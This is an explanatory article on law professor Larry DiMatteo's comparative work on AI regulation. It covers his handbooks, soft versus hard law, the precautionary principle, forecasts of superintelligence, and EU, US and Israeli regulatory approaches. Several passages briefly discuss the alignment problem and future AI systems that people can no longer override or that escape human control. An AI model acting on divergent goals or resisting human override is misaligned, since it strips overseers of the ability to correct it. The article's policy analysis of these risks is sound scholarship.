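# Larry DiMatteo on comparative approaches to regulating artificial intelligence

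## DiMatteo's writings on AI and the terms of the comparison

Artificial intelligence (AI) has reached most legal systems at about the same time. Some legislatures write new statutes for it, some leave judges to apply existing law, and many governments begin with unenforceable ethical guidelines. Scholars of comparative law compare such responses to judge what each does well or badly. Larry A. DiMatteo, a professor at the University of Florida, came to AI from comparative law, and from contract law in particular. Between 2022 and 2025 he co-edited three Cambridge handbooks on AI, consumer law and the governance of technology, and he wrote or co-wrote one chapter in each.

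DiMatteo studied law at Cornell and took a doctorate in business and commercial law at Monash University in Australia, according to the Warrington College of Business' profile *Larry Alan Di Matteo*. He has held the Huber Hurst chair at Warrington, the University of Florida's business school, since 2005, and has been affiliated with the university's law school since 2010, according to a University of Florida CV (2024). He is a former editor-in-chief of the *American Business Law Journal*. He has about 160 publications, including some 20 books, mostly on contracts and international sales. Many are comparative, including volumes he co-edited on British and American contract law and on Chinese contract law. He also wrote about non-binding rules well before he wrote about AI. The University of Florida law school's page *Larry A. DiMatteo* lists a 2013 article and a 2014 chapter on "soft law"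 in international commercial arbitration, where arbitrators sometimes draw on principles that no legislature has enacted.

Sproule (2024), in *Huber Hurst Professor publishes book on AI and consumer law*, dates DiMatteo's turn to technology to the preceding five years and counts seven books on law and technology in that time, including one then forthcoming on the metaverse. Besides the three handbooks, DiMatteo has co-edited volumes on smart contracts (programs that carry out the terms of an agreement automatically) and on the practice of law in the digital age.

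### The three handbooks

The first is DiMatteo, Poncibò and Cannarsa's *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2022. Cristina Poncibò is a professor of comparative private law at Turin, and Michel Cannarsa is dean of law at Lyon Catholic University. The book's 28 chapters cover subjects including contracts, company law, accidents, patents, copyright, ethics and AI judges. According to the publisher's description, it recommends ways to make AI compatible with existing legal rules, principles and democratic values, which suggests that AI should adapt to the law more than the law should adapt to AI.

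DiMatteo wrote the opening chapter, *Artificial Intelligence: The Promise of Disruption*, alone. In its fifteen pages, he asks when law should act ahead of harm and reviews European, Israeli and American policy documents. The latest official documents he uses date from 2020, the year before the European Commission proposed what became the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on AI.

The second handbook, *The Cambridge Handbook of AI and Consumer Law* (2024), grew out of a 2023 conference funded by the universities of Galway and Florida. Geraint Howells, a consumer law specialist at the University of Galway, replaced Cannarsa as third editor, alongside DiMatteo and Poncibó. Their preface begins with the familiar reason for consumer law, that consumers know less than businesses and bargain from a weaker position. They argue that AI makes this worse because a system can find and exploit weaknesses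 in how people think. They want to raise awareness of the danger and expect that awareness to encourage "preemptive regulation". This is a firmer call for early action than anything in the publisher's description of the 2022 book, but the three editors made it jointly.

DiMatteo's own contribution is a chapter with Marta Infantino, who teaches comparative private law at Trieste. In *AI, Lawyers, and Consumers*, Infantino and DiMatteo (2024) ask how far AI tools can replace human lawyers for ordinary people, and what duties the tools' suppliers and the lawyers who use them should have.

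DiMatteo edited the third volume, *The Cambridge Handbook of the Governance of Technology* (2025), with Roger Brownsword of King's College London, a legal theorist of technology who had written the foreword to the 2022 handbook and the last chapter of the 2024 one. The book covers more than AI and is gloomier in tone, with "discontent" in the titles of two of its five parts. Its stated aim is to find the right mix of governance structures inside and outside the law. Colin Gavaghan and Andrew Charlesworth's chapter, *Technology's Ability to Escape the Legal System* (2025), collects recent cases in which a technology escaped the rules meant for it. *Technology, Governance, and Human Dignity*, Green's (2026) review of the book, draws out the further worry that technology advances faster than people can learn enough about it to decide which values the law should protect.

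DiMatteo's chapter in this third book is *Governance of Lawyering and Lawyering Governance of AI* (2025), which he wrote with Francisco de Elizalde. They propose treating the people who build and run AI systems as professionals, with duties modeled on those of lawyers.

### Who wrote what

Cambridge University Press's website lists a handbook's editors above every chapter, where readers expect the author's name. This can mislead readers about DiMatteo's views on comparison. *AI and the Law* (2022), the last chapter of the first handbook, has "Comparative Perspectives" in its subtitle, and its web page lists DiMatteo first of three names. The printed table of contents shows that Poncibò and Cannarsa wrote it. The suggestion in its summary that AI is itself a "regulatory technology", with effects that may run contrary to public law, is therefore theirs.

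The opening chapter of the 2024 handbook, *AI and Consumers*, has the same problem. Cambridge lists all three editors as its authors, but Howells plainly wrote it. He writes as "I", mentions DiMatteo in the third person, and admits to a touch of imposter syndrome about the technology. He also counts at least a dozen uncertainties about AI and consumers, beginning with what AI is, and warns against sacrificing recently won consumer rights to technical progress. DiMatteo may well agree with all of this, but the views are Howells's.

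Cambridge's page for the 2025 chapter wrongly lists Brownsword as an author and omits de Elizalde, who co-wrote it. The handbook's contents list names DiMatteo and de Elizalde. DiMatteo's profile at the Warrington College of Business has two entries for the chapter, one with de Elizalde and one without. The profile also lists the chapter he wrote with Infantino under a different title, "Artificial Intelligence: Legal Services and Consumer Protection", so a search by title can miss it.

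### Comparison as an editorial method

In the 2022 handbook, the editors do much of their comparing through their choice of contributors, who work in thirteen countries: Austria, China, Estonia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. For two subjects, the editors also commissioned matching chapters from both sides of the Atlantic.

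One of the two is tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongful harm without having a contract with whoever caused it. Robert Heverly and Jonas Knetsch each wrote a chapter called *Are Existing Tort Theories Ready for AI?* (2022), Heverly on the United States and Knetsch on continental Europe. Heverly trusts the courts to cope and thinks the foundations of tort law can stay largely as they are. Knetsch starts by asking how to adapt the legal framework to accidents that intelligent devices cause. Two authors are weak evidence of a difference between American and European legal cultures. The other pair concerns patents, with Susan Tull covering the United States and Nicholas Fox, Yelena Morozova and Luigi Distefano covering the European Patent Office.

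The method lets specialists describe the system they know, but it does not require any of them to compare the systems. A reader of two chapters on the same question must work out whether their authors disagree about the law, about the technology or only about emphasis. The pairing is also incomplete, since Gerald Spindler's chapter on copyright gives the European perspective but no American chapter is paired with it.

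DiMatteo describes the book's perspective as "truly interdisciplinary and global". "Interdisciplinary" is fair, because technologists wrote some of it, but "global" is generous. Nine of the thirteen countries where its authors work are in western or central Europe or the Baltic, and the book does not necessarily study the law of each author's country. The only jurisdictions named in chapter titles are the United States, Europe and European institutions, with no mention of China, Japan or Turkey.

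Despite its subtitle, *Comparative Perspectives*, the 2024 handbook is mostly a study of EU law. All three of the library subject headings printed in the book concern European Union countries. The editors say in the preface that they focus on EU law on the public-law side, and several chapter titles show the same focus. In the detailed table of contents, American law appears in the headings of only one chapter, by Infantino and DiMatteo, which has sections comparing legal practice and the governance of AI in American and European jurisdictions. Howells also remarks that during his years in Asia he found consumer law less developed than in Europe and technological development a much stronger political force.

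The EU adopted the AI Act in May 2024, while the book was in production, so the contributors had been writing about drafts. DiMatteo and colleagues added a statement at the front saying that the overall concept had survived and listing what had changed, including the definition of AI, the classification of high-risk systems and new rules for general-purpose AI (models that can serve many purposes). These changes are significant, so readers of the 2024 chapters need to check each detail against the Act, which the EU amended again in 2026.

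Brownsword and DiMatteo organized the 2025 handbook differently, more by kind of governance (law, technical design, the legal profession's own tools) than by country.

### Hard law, soft law and the timing of rules

DiMatteo tends to use the technical terms of regulation without stopping to define them, as lawyers writing for lawyers do.

**Hard law** consists of binding rules that courts or public authorities can enforce. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, a company that misuses personal data risks a fine.

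**Soft law** consists of non-binding norms, such as ethical guidelines, recommendations, voluntary commitments and most technical standards. An example is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group prepared for the European Commission in 2019. The guidelines list seven requirements, including transparency and human oversight, but do not legally bind developers.

DiMatteo's 2022 chapter covers both hard and soft law. He asks how far existing contract, tort and intellectual property law can cope with AI, expects that lawmakers will eventually need specialized regulation, and reviews soft-law documents such as the expert group's guidelines. But he contrasts hard and soft law by name only in passing, when he observes that ethical AI is especially important where hard law rules are missing. By 2025 the contrast is central. The published summary of *Governance of Lawyering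 and Lawyering Governance of AI* classes standardization, best practices and ethical guidelines as soft law, and a blend of existing law and new regulations as hard law. DiMatteo and de Elizalde expect that both kinds will be needed.

The line between the two is less clear than the definitions suggest. Industry standards can strongly influence how courts decide tort liability, according to an article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. A non-binding standard may therefore later help a judge decide whether a developer was careless.

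The next two terms differ in timing. **Ex ante regulation** applies before anyone uses a product. Under the AI Act, for instance, the provider of a high-risk system must meet mandatory requirements before putting it on the market. **Ex post regulation** imposes liability or penalties after harm has occurred. For example, AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) reports that a federal judge in the United States refused to dismiss the wrongful death claim that Megan Garcia brought against the chatbot company Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide.

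A claim of that general kind does not depend on an AI statute, because tort law already requires everyone, including AI developers, to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property. The duty exists before any harm occurs, and a sensible company will adjust its conduct to avoid being sued. But enforcement comes afterward, since nobody inspects the product in advance and a court examines it only once someone has been hurt and has the means to sue.

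Other contributors to the handbooks use these words a little differently. In his 2024 chapter on the AI Act, Martin Ebers uses "ex post surveillance" in a heading to mean that authorities in EU member states monitor products already on sale, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Howells similarly contrasts the ex ante controls of the AI Act with consumer law, which governs what is on the market. Consumer law in this sense falls between the two definitions above, because an authority can act against a misleading practice before a particular customer has lost money.

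The distinction between hard and soft law is independent of the distinction between ex ante and ex post regulation. A company that follows a voluntary design standard before launch is observing a soft, ex ante rule, while a court that orders it to pay damages is applying hard law ex post. DiMatteo's account of an Israeli proposal in the 2022 chapter depends on separating the two distinctions, since the proposal recommends both legislation and self-regulation ex ante for the most dangerous activities.

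That proposal is an early example in his writing of a **risk-based approach**, which matches the strictness of the rules to the danger posed by a particular use of AI. The AI Act, the best-known example, bans some uses outright, imposes mandatory requirements on high-risk ones and regulates the rest much more lightly. Because the rules depend more on the use than on the underlying technology, the same software may face heavy duties in one setting and almost none in another.

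The effect of a law of this kind depends heavily on where it draws its lines. Howells complains that the European reforms protect people well but only within the high-risk category, whereas he expects AI to affect consumers most through advertising and marketing. He overstates this slightly, since the Act's bans, such as those on certain manipulative techniques, also apply in consumer markets. But most personalized advertising is neither banned nor high-risk, so consumers must rely mainly on other law for protection.

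## When the law should act on a new technology

A legislature that regulates a technology early has to guess what people will do with it. One that waits knows more, but by then companies and customers may depend on the technology too heavily for regulation to have much effect. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in 1980, and DiMatteo tries to settle it for AI in his 2022 chapter. He thinks lawmakers can usually wait, but that with AI they will at some point have to act before the harm appears.

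### Why waiting usually works

DiMatteo writes that lawmakers can respond to changes in society or steer them in advance by setting limits. In his view, law has mostly developed by reacting, which results in **legal lag**, the delay between a new development and the law's response to it. He regards this lag as generally good, because rules written too early may stifle an invention and discourage further ones.

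DiMatteo's evidence is the internet. Libertarians wanted to leave it alone so that it could develop, while those he calls traditionalists wanted targeted law because the technology was new and its dangers unknown. The libertarians won, and he attributes the internet's central place in daily life to their victory. He thinks the decision was right, "at least in the beginning", because ordinary contract, tort and intellectual property law could deal with the abuses that arose.

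American lawmakers did write special rules for the early internet, and some of those rules helped it grow by giving internet companies more freedom. In 1996 Congress shielded websites from most liability for what their users post, and in 1998 it added a conditional protection against copyright claims. Waiting to regulate also had drawbacks. DiMatteo cites the General Data Protection Regulation as a response to the power of social media companies and big data, but it has applied only since 2018, when the largest of those companies were already among the most valuable in the world.

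### Why AI is different

DiMatteo argues that the law's lag behind technology did little harm while change was gradual, but that technology is now too complex and develops too fast for lawmakers to follow at their old pace. He has in mind two stages of future AI: "superintelligence", which makes decisions independently but which people can still override, and "super-superintelligence", which people can no longer override. (Most writers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability, whether or not anyone controls it.) If the law still lags when such systems arrive, he expects any regulation to be futile.

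The specific danger he names is the alignment problem, in which a system acts on values or goals that differ from those of the people it serves. He compares this to the agency problem in company law, where directors' interests diverge from those of the company and its shareholders. The comparison is good, and it can go further than he takes it. Shareholders protect themselves partly through their power to remove directors, which they would lose with a system that nobody can override.

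DiMatteo concludes that the law will have to "jump ahead", and compares this to the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's argument that species evolve in occasional bursts as well as gradually. DiMatteo wants the law to change before a disaster, and the comparison doesn't fully support this. Species do not adapt to conditions that have yet to arrive, and legislatures often make sudden changes after a disaster.

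A better reason for acting early is that some mistakes cannot be undone. Legislators who waited too long to regulate the internet could still pass a data protection law, but if they wait too long to regulate AI that nobody can override, they may be unable to correct the mistake, even if the technology develops slowly. Rapid development matters because it leaves less time to notice the problem.

### Old categories and new statutes

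DiMatteo borrows two terms from Brownsword to explain how courts and legislatures should divide the work. **Coherentism** means fitting new technologies into existing legal categories. DiMatteo's example is trespass, an ancient claim against interference with property, which litigants have used against people who improperly took up their bandwidth. In 2000, for instance, a federal court in California relied on trespass rather than a new internet statute when it ordered Bidder's Edge, a website that compared online auctions, to stop its software from automatically searching eBay.

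Existing legal categories can fit new situations awkwardly. Brownsword recalls the English judge Lord Wilberforce's remark that courts had to force modern transactions into "the marked slots of offer, acceptance and consideration", the traditional elements of a contract. In 2003 California's Supreme Court refused to apply the law of trespass to a former Intel employee's mass emails to the company's staff, because the emails had not damaged Intel's computers or impaired their operation.

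**Regulatory instrumentalism** means making whatever new rules best serve a policy aim, whether or not they fit existing doctrine. An instrumentalist would ask how much automated searching is good for competition and for website operators, not whether it resembles meddling with someone's goods.

DiMatteo wants the law to rely first on existing concepts, which he expects to be flexible enough to control abuse in the early stages of AI. His condition is that lawyers openly discuss what purpose they serve by stretching an old concept. He wants new, specialized laws to follow when the old concepts reach their limits, which he describes as the point at which efficiency must yield to democracy and human dignity.

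Those are two separate tests, and they can lead to different conclusions. An old concept may fail in a trivial case, or it may apply easily and still produce a bad result, as when ordinary contract law upholds a customer's consent to monitoring that most people would find degrading. Timing is also a problem, because courts usually act only after harm has occurred. A legislature that waited for them to find the limits of a concept would act late when DiMatteo wants it to act early.

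### Two versions of precaution

DiMatteo turns to the precautionary principle in environmental law to support early action. He quotes Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), under which states facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. According to the commentary in GDRC's *The Rio Declaration*, this was the first global codification of the precautionary approach, and anticipation is central to that approach.

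DiMatteo restates the principle "more simply" as a rule that nobody should take an action whose consequences are uncertain and potentially dangerous. He therefore says that any technological advance that may endanger human dignity, human rights or democratic processes should be prohibited "despite its perceived benefits".

DiMatteo's restatement of the principle is much stronger than the Rio text, which covers only serious or irreversible damage and lets states choose their own measures as long as they are cost-effective. His restatement sets no minimum level of danger, requires a prohibition, and does not weigh the benefits.

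Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to decide which emergency patients doctors see first, and nobody yet knows how this would affect the patients. A regulator following the Rio approach could require trials or a doctor's review without first proving that the system is harmful. Under DiMatteo's wording, the hospital could not use the system at all.

Few important technologies would have passed DiMatteo's test when they were new. The early internet would have failed it, since its dangers were unknown and some turned out to be dangers to democracy. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong versions of precaution forbid every course of action, because doing nothing also carries risks. His objection applies here because DiMatteo hopes that AI will help against climate change and pandemics, so the effects of banning it would also be uncertain and potentially dangerous.

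The weaker Rio version would serve DiMatteo better. It would support the study he wants of an AI system's social and economic effects, before anyone builds the system and throughout its life, without requiring him to give up the benefits he expects from AI.

### Encouraging AI now and prohibiting some of it later

The strong version is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter. On its first page, DiMatteo writes that advanced AI cannot be prevented, and that even if someone could delay it, there are strong arguments for encouraging it. Later he writes that "truly autonomous" systems may have to be prohibited in the long term. He also compares superintelligence with human cloning, which he says is universally condemned, though he expects secret laboratories to attempt it anyway.

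DiMatteo's positions are easier to reconcile if the short term is separated from the long term. He can consistently encourage today's AI, require that it be monitored, and reserve a ban for a later kind. Where he draws the line depends more on whether people can control a system than on when it is built, since one of his few firm rules is that AI must always allow for human intervention. On this reading, he would encourage systems that people can override and prohibit those they cannot.

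If advanced AI really is unpreventable, a ban on its most dangerous form may fail too. DiMatteo could reply that a ban can still reduce the number of such systems, as he seems to believe about cloning, but then "not preventable" is too strong. Research on the permitted systems may also lead directly to the prohibited ones, so legislators would have to write the long-term rule in the short term, while every system on the market was still permitted.

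This defense does not work for his restatement of the precautionary principle, because the restatement has no exception for the short term and plenty of existing AI is both uncertain in its effects and potentially dangerous.

### McGinnis's case for support over restraint

DiMatteo warmly praises John O. McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University who rejects this kind of regulation altogether. McGinnis wrote the handbook's penultimate chapter, *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022). According to its published summary, existential threats from AI are neither imminent nor probable, and regulators could not tell which lines of research create them. Rules in one country might strengthen rogue nations, and an international ban would be difficult or impossible to verify. McGinnis wants governments to subsidize AI that does not pose an existential threat.

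McGinnis had made this case at greater length twelve years earlier in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He argues there that people fear hostile machines because they tend to imagine AI as human. People want power and resist constraint because evolution favored ancestors who put themselves first, but AI need not have that history. He thinks AI is more likely to be indifferent to human welfare than malicious, and that programmers can correct indifference more easily than malice.

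McGinnis's argument against bans applies even if the danger is large. Making a nuclear bomb takes large facilities and a few known technologies, and governments still struggle to verify that others are not making one. AI research, he wrote, has many possible routes and could take place in a garage. A country that gave it up would leave it to worse governments. He would instead start a modest program in which panels of scientists award grants for "friendly" AI, much as the National Institutes of Health fund medical research. If safe AI stayed ahead, it could help people guard against unsafe AI and foresee the dangers of other technologies.

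McGinnis admits that malevolence could emerge from some line of research and that his plan might fail. These admissions strengthen his case, because it then rests on comparing policies. Subsidizing the wrong project wastes some money, whereas banning the wrong one may lose a medical advance or give a hostile state a military advantage.

McGinnis's argument is weakest in 2026 where it assumes that a few researchers could build advanced AI in a garage. Developers of the most capable models need specialized chips and enormous data centers, which inspectors can find more easily than a few researchers with computers. But a government that restrains its own companies may still lose their models to spies. If officials cannot tell which research is dangerous, as McGinnis argues, grant panels will have some of the same trouble deciding which research is safe, even with scientists on them.

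Uncertainty alone does not excuse inaction either. An article on Lawfare replies to computer scientists who think AI risk is too uncertain to justify regulation, pointing out that regulators have often had to act without exact figures for a danger. McGinnis therefore cannot reject regulation just because the risk is speculative; he also needs his claims about verification and rival states.

DiMatteo calls McGinnis's argument "eloquent" and ends his chapter by stating that AI is not a case for the precautionary principle, though he may only be summarizing McGinnis there. Ten pages earlier, he presented the principle as a plausible framework for regulating future technology, and he never says which position he prefers. He and McGinnis clearly both want to encourage AI.

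### How far away is superintelligence?

DiMatteo's chapter appeared in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT. He thought people had exaggerated the dangers of AI, because a "large chasm" separated existing systems from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. He wrote that superintelligence "may be decades away", but he wanted people to start preparing for it.

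Some forecasters now expect it much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI, that the AI company Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as in the past and that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of such a large AI-driven speedup by November below 4%.

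In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR's estimate concerns only the automation of AI research. AI that excels at that work might still lack the data it needs to master other fields. He also suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains about as much of the acceleration as AI assistance does. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes a position in between and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

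The view that AGI is "decades" away still has expert support. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports on a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) surveyed in April and May 2026. Their median date for AGI was 2050, under a demanding definition that included a limit on cost. But they answered months before METR published its estimate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. Those errors make 2050 a poor date for a legislature to rely on, though they do not prove it wrong.

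None of these milestones exactly matches DiMatteo's threshold, because AI might surpass every expert and remain under human control, while a less capable system might escape that control. The forecasts are still the best available guide to how much time lawmakers have.

If the shorter timelines for advanced AI are even roughly right, DiMatteo's reasons for acting early become stronger, but his sequence of steps becomes too slow. He expects courts to adapt old law first and legislators to step in once its limits show. The EU took three years to adopt the AI Act after it was proposed, and a comparable statute begun today would not pass until well after 2027. McGinnis's premise that the danger is not imminent would be wrong, although his worry about rival states becomes more pressing if a short lead could decide who controls the technology.

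Tying a law to a predicted date would be unwise, because the predictions keep changing. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Mowshowitz argues that a good plan has to work whether or not the decisive events happen in 2027. A legislature could follow that advice by passing a rule now that takes effect only under a stated condition, for example when a developer can no longer show that people can stop or correct its system. Such a rule would burden few companies while their systems remained controllable, and so would keep much of the benefit that DiMatteo sees in legal lag. It would also require a reliable test of control, and McGinnis doubts that regulators can recognize a dangerous system in time.

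## European, American and Israeli approaches compared

In his 2022 chapter, DiMatteo reviews official documents from Europe, the United States and Israel. He explains that the literature is so large that he concentrates on the European Union and the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organization with 46 member countries. He gives American policy one paragraph in this part of the chapter, and includes Israel because a Council of Europe report he was already using contained an Israeli study.

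DiMatteo's 2022 chapter describes none of China's AI rules, and the headings of his 2024 chapter with Infantino mention only American and European law. The omission is surprising because he has co-edited a book on Chinese contract law. It is also significant because *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation, counts China's 2023 rules on generative AI among the earliest binding ones.

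### European principles

DiMatteo draws on two Council of Europe documents. The first, a 2020 report by a committee on AI, collects broad ethical themes such as justice, privacy, responsibility and dignity. In the second, a more specific recommendation from 2019, the Council's Commissioner for Human Rights asks public authorities to assess a system's effect on human rights before they buy or develop it, and to check that people will keep meaningful control of it throughout its life. The Commissioner also recommends that no system be too complex for human review and that independent bodies oversee all systems.

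The recommendation also says that AI must always remain under human control, even when it can make decisions independently. DiMatteo calls this the most meaningful protection and thinks it would largely settle fears of an AI takeover. That would require engineers to know how to guarantee control and someone to have the power to make them do it. He writes that the recommendation "prohibits" discriminatory systems, but it is soft law, and there was no fine for ignoring it. The Council later produced a treaty on AI, which the EU, the United States and Israel all signed in September 2024. The treaty gives governments considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies.

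DiMatteo discusses the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines, which say that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. "Robust" means that a system works safely and reliably, with safeguards against any unintended adverse impacts. He agrees that safeguards are vital, but calls this general wording "specious and without meaningful content". He is right, because telling engineers to prevent every unintended adverse effect doesn't tell them what to build or test.

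He lists the group's seven requirements without criticizing them:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, nondiscrimination and fairness
- environmental and societal well-being
- accountability

He could have made the same complaint about some of these. "Societal well-being" is no easier to test than the absence of unintended effects.

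### An American research plan

DiMatteo describes a 2016 US federal plan for AI research that has three levels. The bottom level covers matters common to all AI work: ethical, legal and social implications, safety and security, technical standards, shared data and a capable workforce. The middle level is basic research, divided into long-term investments, such as general AI and robotics, and human-machine collaboration. The top level lists the fields that would use the results, from agriculture to transportation.

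DiMatteo considers the plan "well thought out" but expects it to be hard to carry out, because it relies on cooperation between government and business, across industries and across academic disciplines. Federal officials were more hopeful about such cooperation, and their 2019 update of the plan, which he does not cite, added public-private partnerships as a separate strategy.

Neither version of the research plan regulates anyone. The plan could meet all its goals while companies sold harmful products, so it is a poor counterpart to European documents about how developers should behave. In November 2020, the White House budget office issued a closer counterpart, which told federal agencies how to approach regulating AI and warned them against needlessly hampering innovation.

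*The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (Mei and Sag, 2025) follows common usage in calling the American model "market-driven". DiMatteo's chapter does not use the label, and a government research plan would be odd evidence for it.

### Israel's risk model

The most practical idea in this part of the chapter comes from Israel, where a working group on AI ethics and regulation proposed choosing the legal tool according to the risk in a 2020 report to the prime minister. For high-risk activities, the group preferred legislation and self-regulation in advance to leaving the matter to judges afterward. For low-risk ones, it thought standards and self-regulation could be enough, without a dedicated statute. It expected regulators to weigh many factors rather than apply a rigid scale.

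The group's six principles resemble the European ones, except that they include maintaining a competitive market, which is on neither European list.

The group also asked who should regulate. A central AI body would produce consistent policy, but might overregulate and discourage innovation if it applied the same rule everywhere. Separate regulators for each sector could experiment more, but their rules would be less uniform. DiMatteo describes both options without choosing between them. Park (2024), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, reports that Israel has since leaned toward separate regulators, and groups it with the United States and the United Kingdom as countries that fit their rules to particular uses of AI. He contrasts them with the EU, whose "horizontal" approach applies a uniform package of duties to every high-risk system.

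The Israeli model and the AI Act both base regulation on how dangerous a use of AI is. Under the Israeli model, however, regulators could respond to a high risk in hiring differently from a high risk in medicine, while the AI Act prescribes much the same duties for both.

### The AI Act and its 2026 amendment

The AI Act has four tiers. It bans the practices in the top tier, including social scoring, exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people, and inferring emotions at work or school.

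The second tier, high-risk AI, covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, elevators and toys. It also covers stand-alone systems in sensitive areas, including education, employment, credit and policing. Providers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records, allow human oversight, and make their systems adequately accurate and secure. Before selling a system, they must show that they have met these requirements.

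In the third tier, people must be told certain things, for example that they are talking to a chatbot. Other uses have almost no specific duties. General-purpose models have separate rules, with additional ones for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices and €15 million or 3% for other violations, according to Bowen and Lölfing in *Patchwork vs Framework*.

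Five years after the expert group published its guidelines, the Act turned several of the seven requirements, including human oversight, robustness and data governance, into binding duties for high-risk systems. The environmental well-being requirement remained mostly voluntary.

In their 2024 statement, DiMatteo and colleagues listed the EU AI Act's main features as its risk-based approach, its bans and its ex ante requirements. They wrote that the Act aims to make AI safe and compatible with fundamental rights and EU values while encouraging investment, and that most of its provisions would apply after a two-year grace period.

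Their account of the main features is still correct, but the timetable is out of date. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The Commission had wanted the dates to depend on when technical standards were ready, but the negotiators settled on fixed dates. These make it easier for companies to plan, though the standards may still be late.

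The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents the amendment to the AI Act as a way to make compliance easier for business. But the amendment also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says in its guide *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the ban took effect on December 2, 2026. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the amendment through the European Parliament, says in the Parliament's *AI Act* that it extended deadlines but kept the Act's structure.

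DiMatteo describes the structure of the EU's AI Act correctly, but much of it is not yet in use. Authorities began enforcing the Act on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and chatbots must now identify themselves as AI. A company can therefore be penalized under the Act for a banned practice or for a chatbot that doesn't identify itself as AI, but not yet for selling a badly tested high-risk system.

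### The American position in late 2026

The United States has no general federal statute on AI. The White House relies largely on the Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 29, 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

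The dates make it easier to see whether the companies keep their commitments, but these are still soft law. The order of the dates is also awkward, because the companies must hire auditors before the minimum standards are due. A government deadline for an audit makes it easy to mistake voluntary measures for binding ones, and *Comparing Apples to Oranges* warns that people who make this mistake may place too much trust in AI products.

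Binding rules come mainly from the states. Bowen and Lölfing compare three statutes, which differ greatly in what they cover:

- **Texas** has prohibited certain intentional abuses since January 2026, such as AI meant to incite self-harm. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and a company gets 60 days to correct a violation that it can cure.
- **California** has regulated developers of the most powerful models since the same date. Those with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework every year and send the state quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk. Penalties stop at $1 million per violation.
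- **Colorado** passed the statute closest to the AI Act in 2024, with a duty of care against discrimination, annual impact assessments and a right to appeal. In May 2026, before it was due to take effect, the legislature voted to replace it from January 2027 with a much narrower law centered on disclosure. The governor had not yet signed the replacement when Bowen and Lölfing wrote.

President Trump has tried since December 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, but six months later they were regulating it more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the group's argument that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. EPIC has a strong case about a president acting alone, but its claim is too broad if it covers every agency rule, because an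 agency can sometimes override state law when Congress has given it the power.

Congress itself could certainly override state AI laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed doing so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the draft concerns laws on AI development, so it might not affect rules on how employers use a finished product. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain after the Democrats' midterm victory, but thinks that victory could bring a federal standard.

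### A tool that screens job applicants

Suppose a company sells software that scores job applications and recommends whom to interview. The software learned from an employer's past decisions and may repeat any biases in them.

Under the Israeli model, a regulator would first have to judge the risk. A rejected applicant loses a chance at a livelihood and may never learn why, so the regulator could reasonably call the risk high and want legislation before employers use the tool. Software that only sorted applications by date would need at most a standard. The model does not specify what the legislation should contain, which might depend on whether a central AI body or a labor regulator wrote it.

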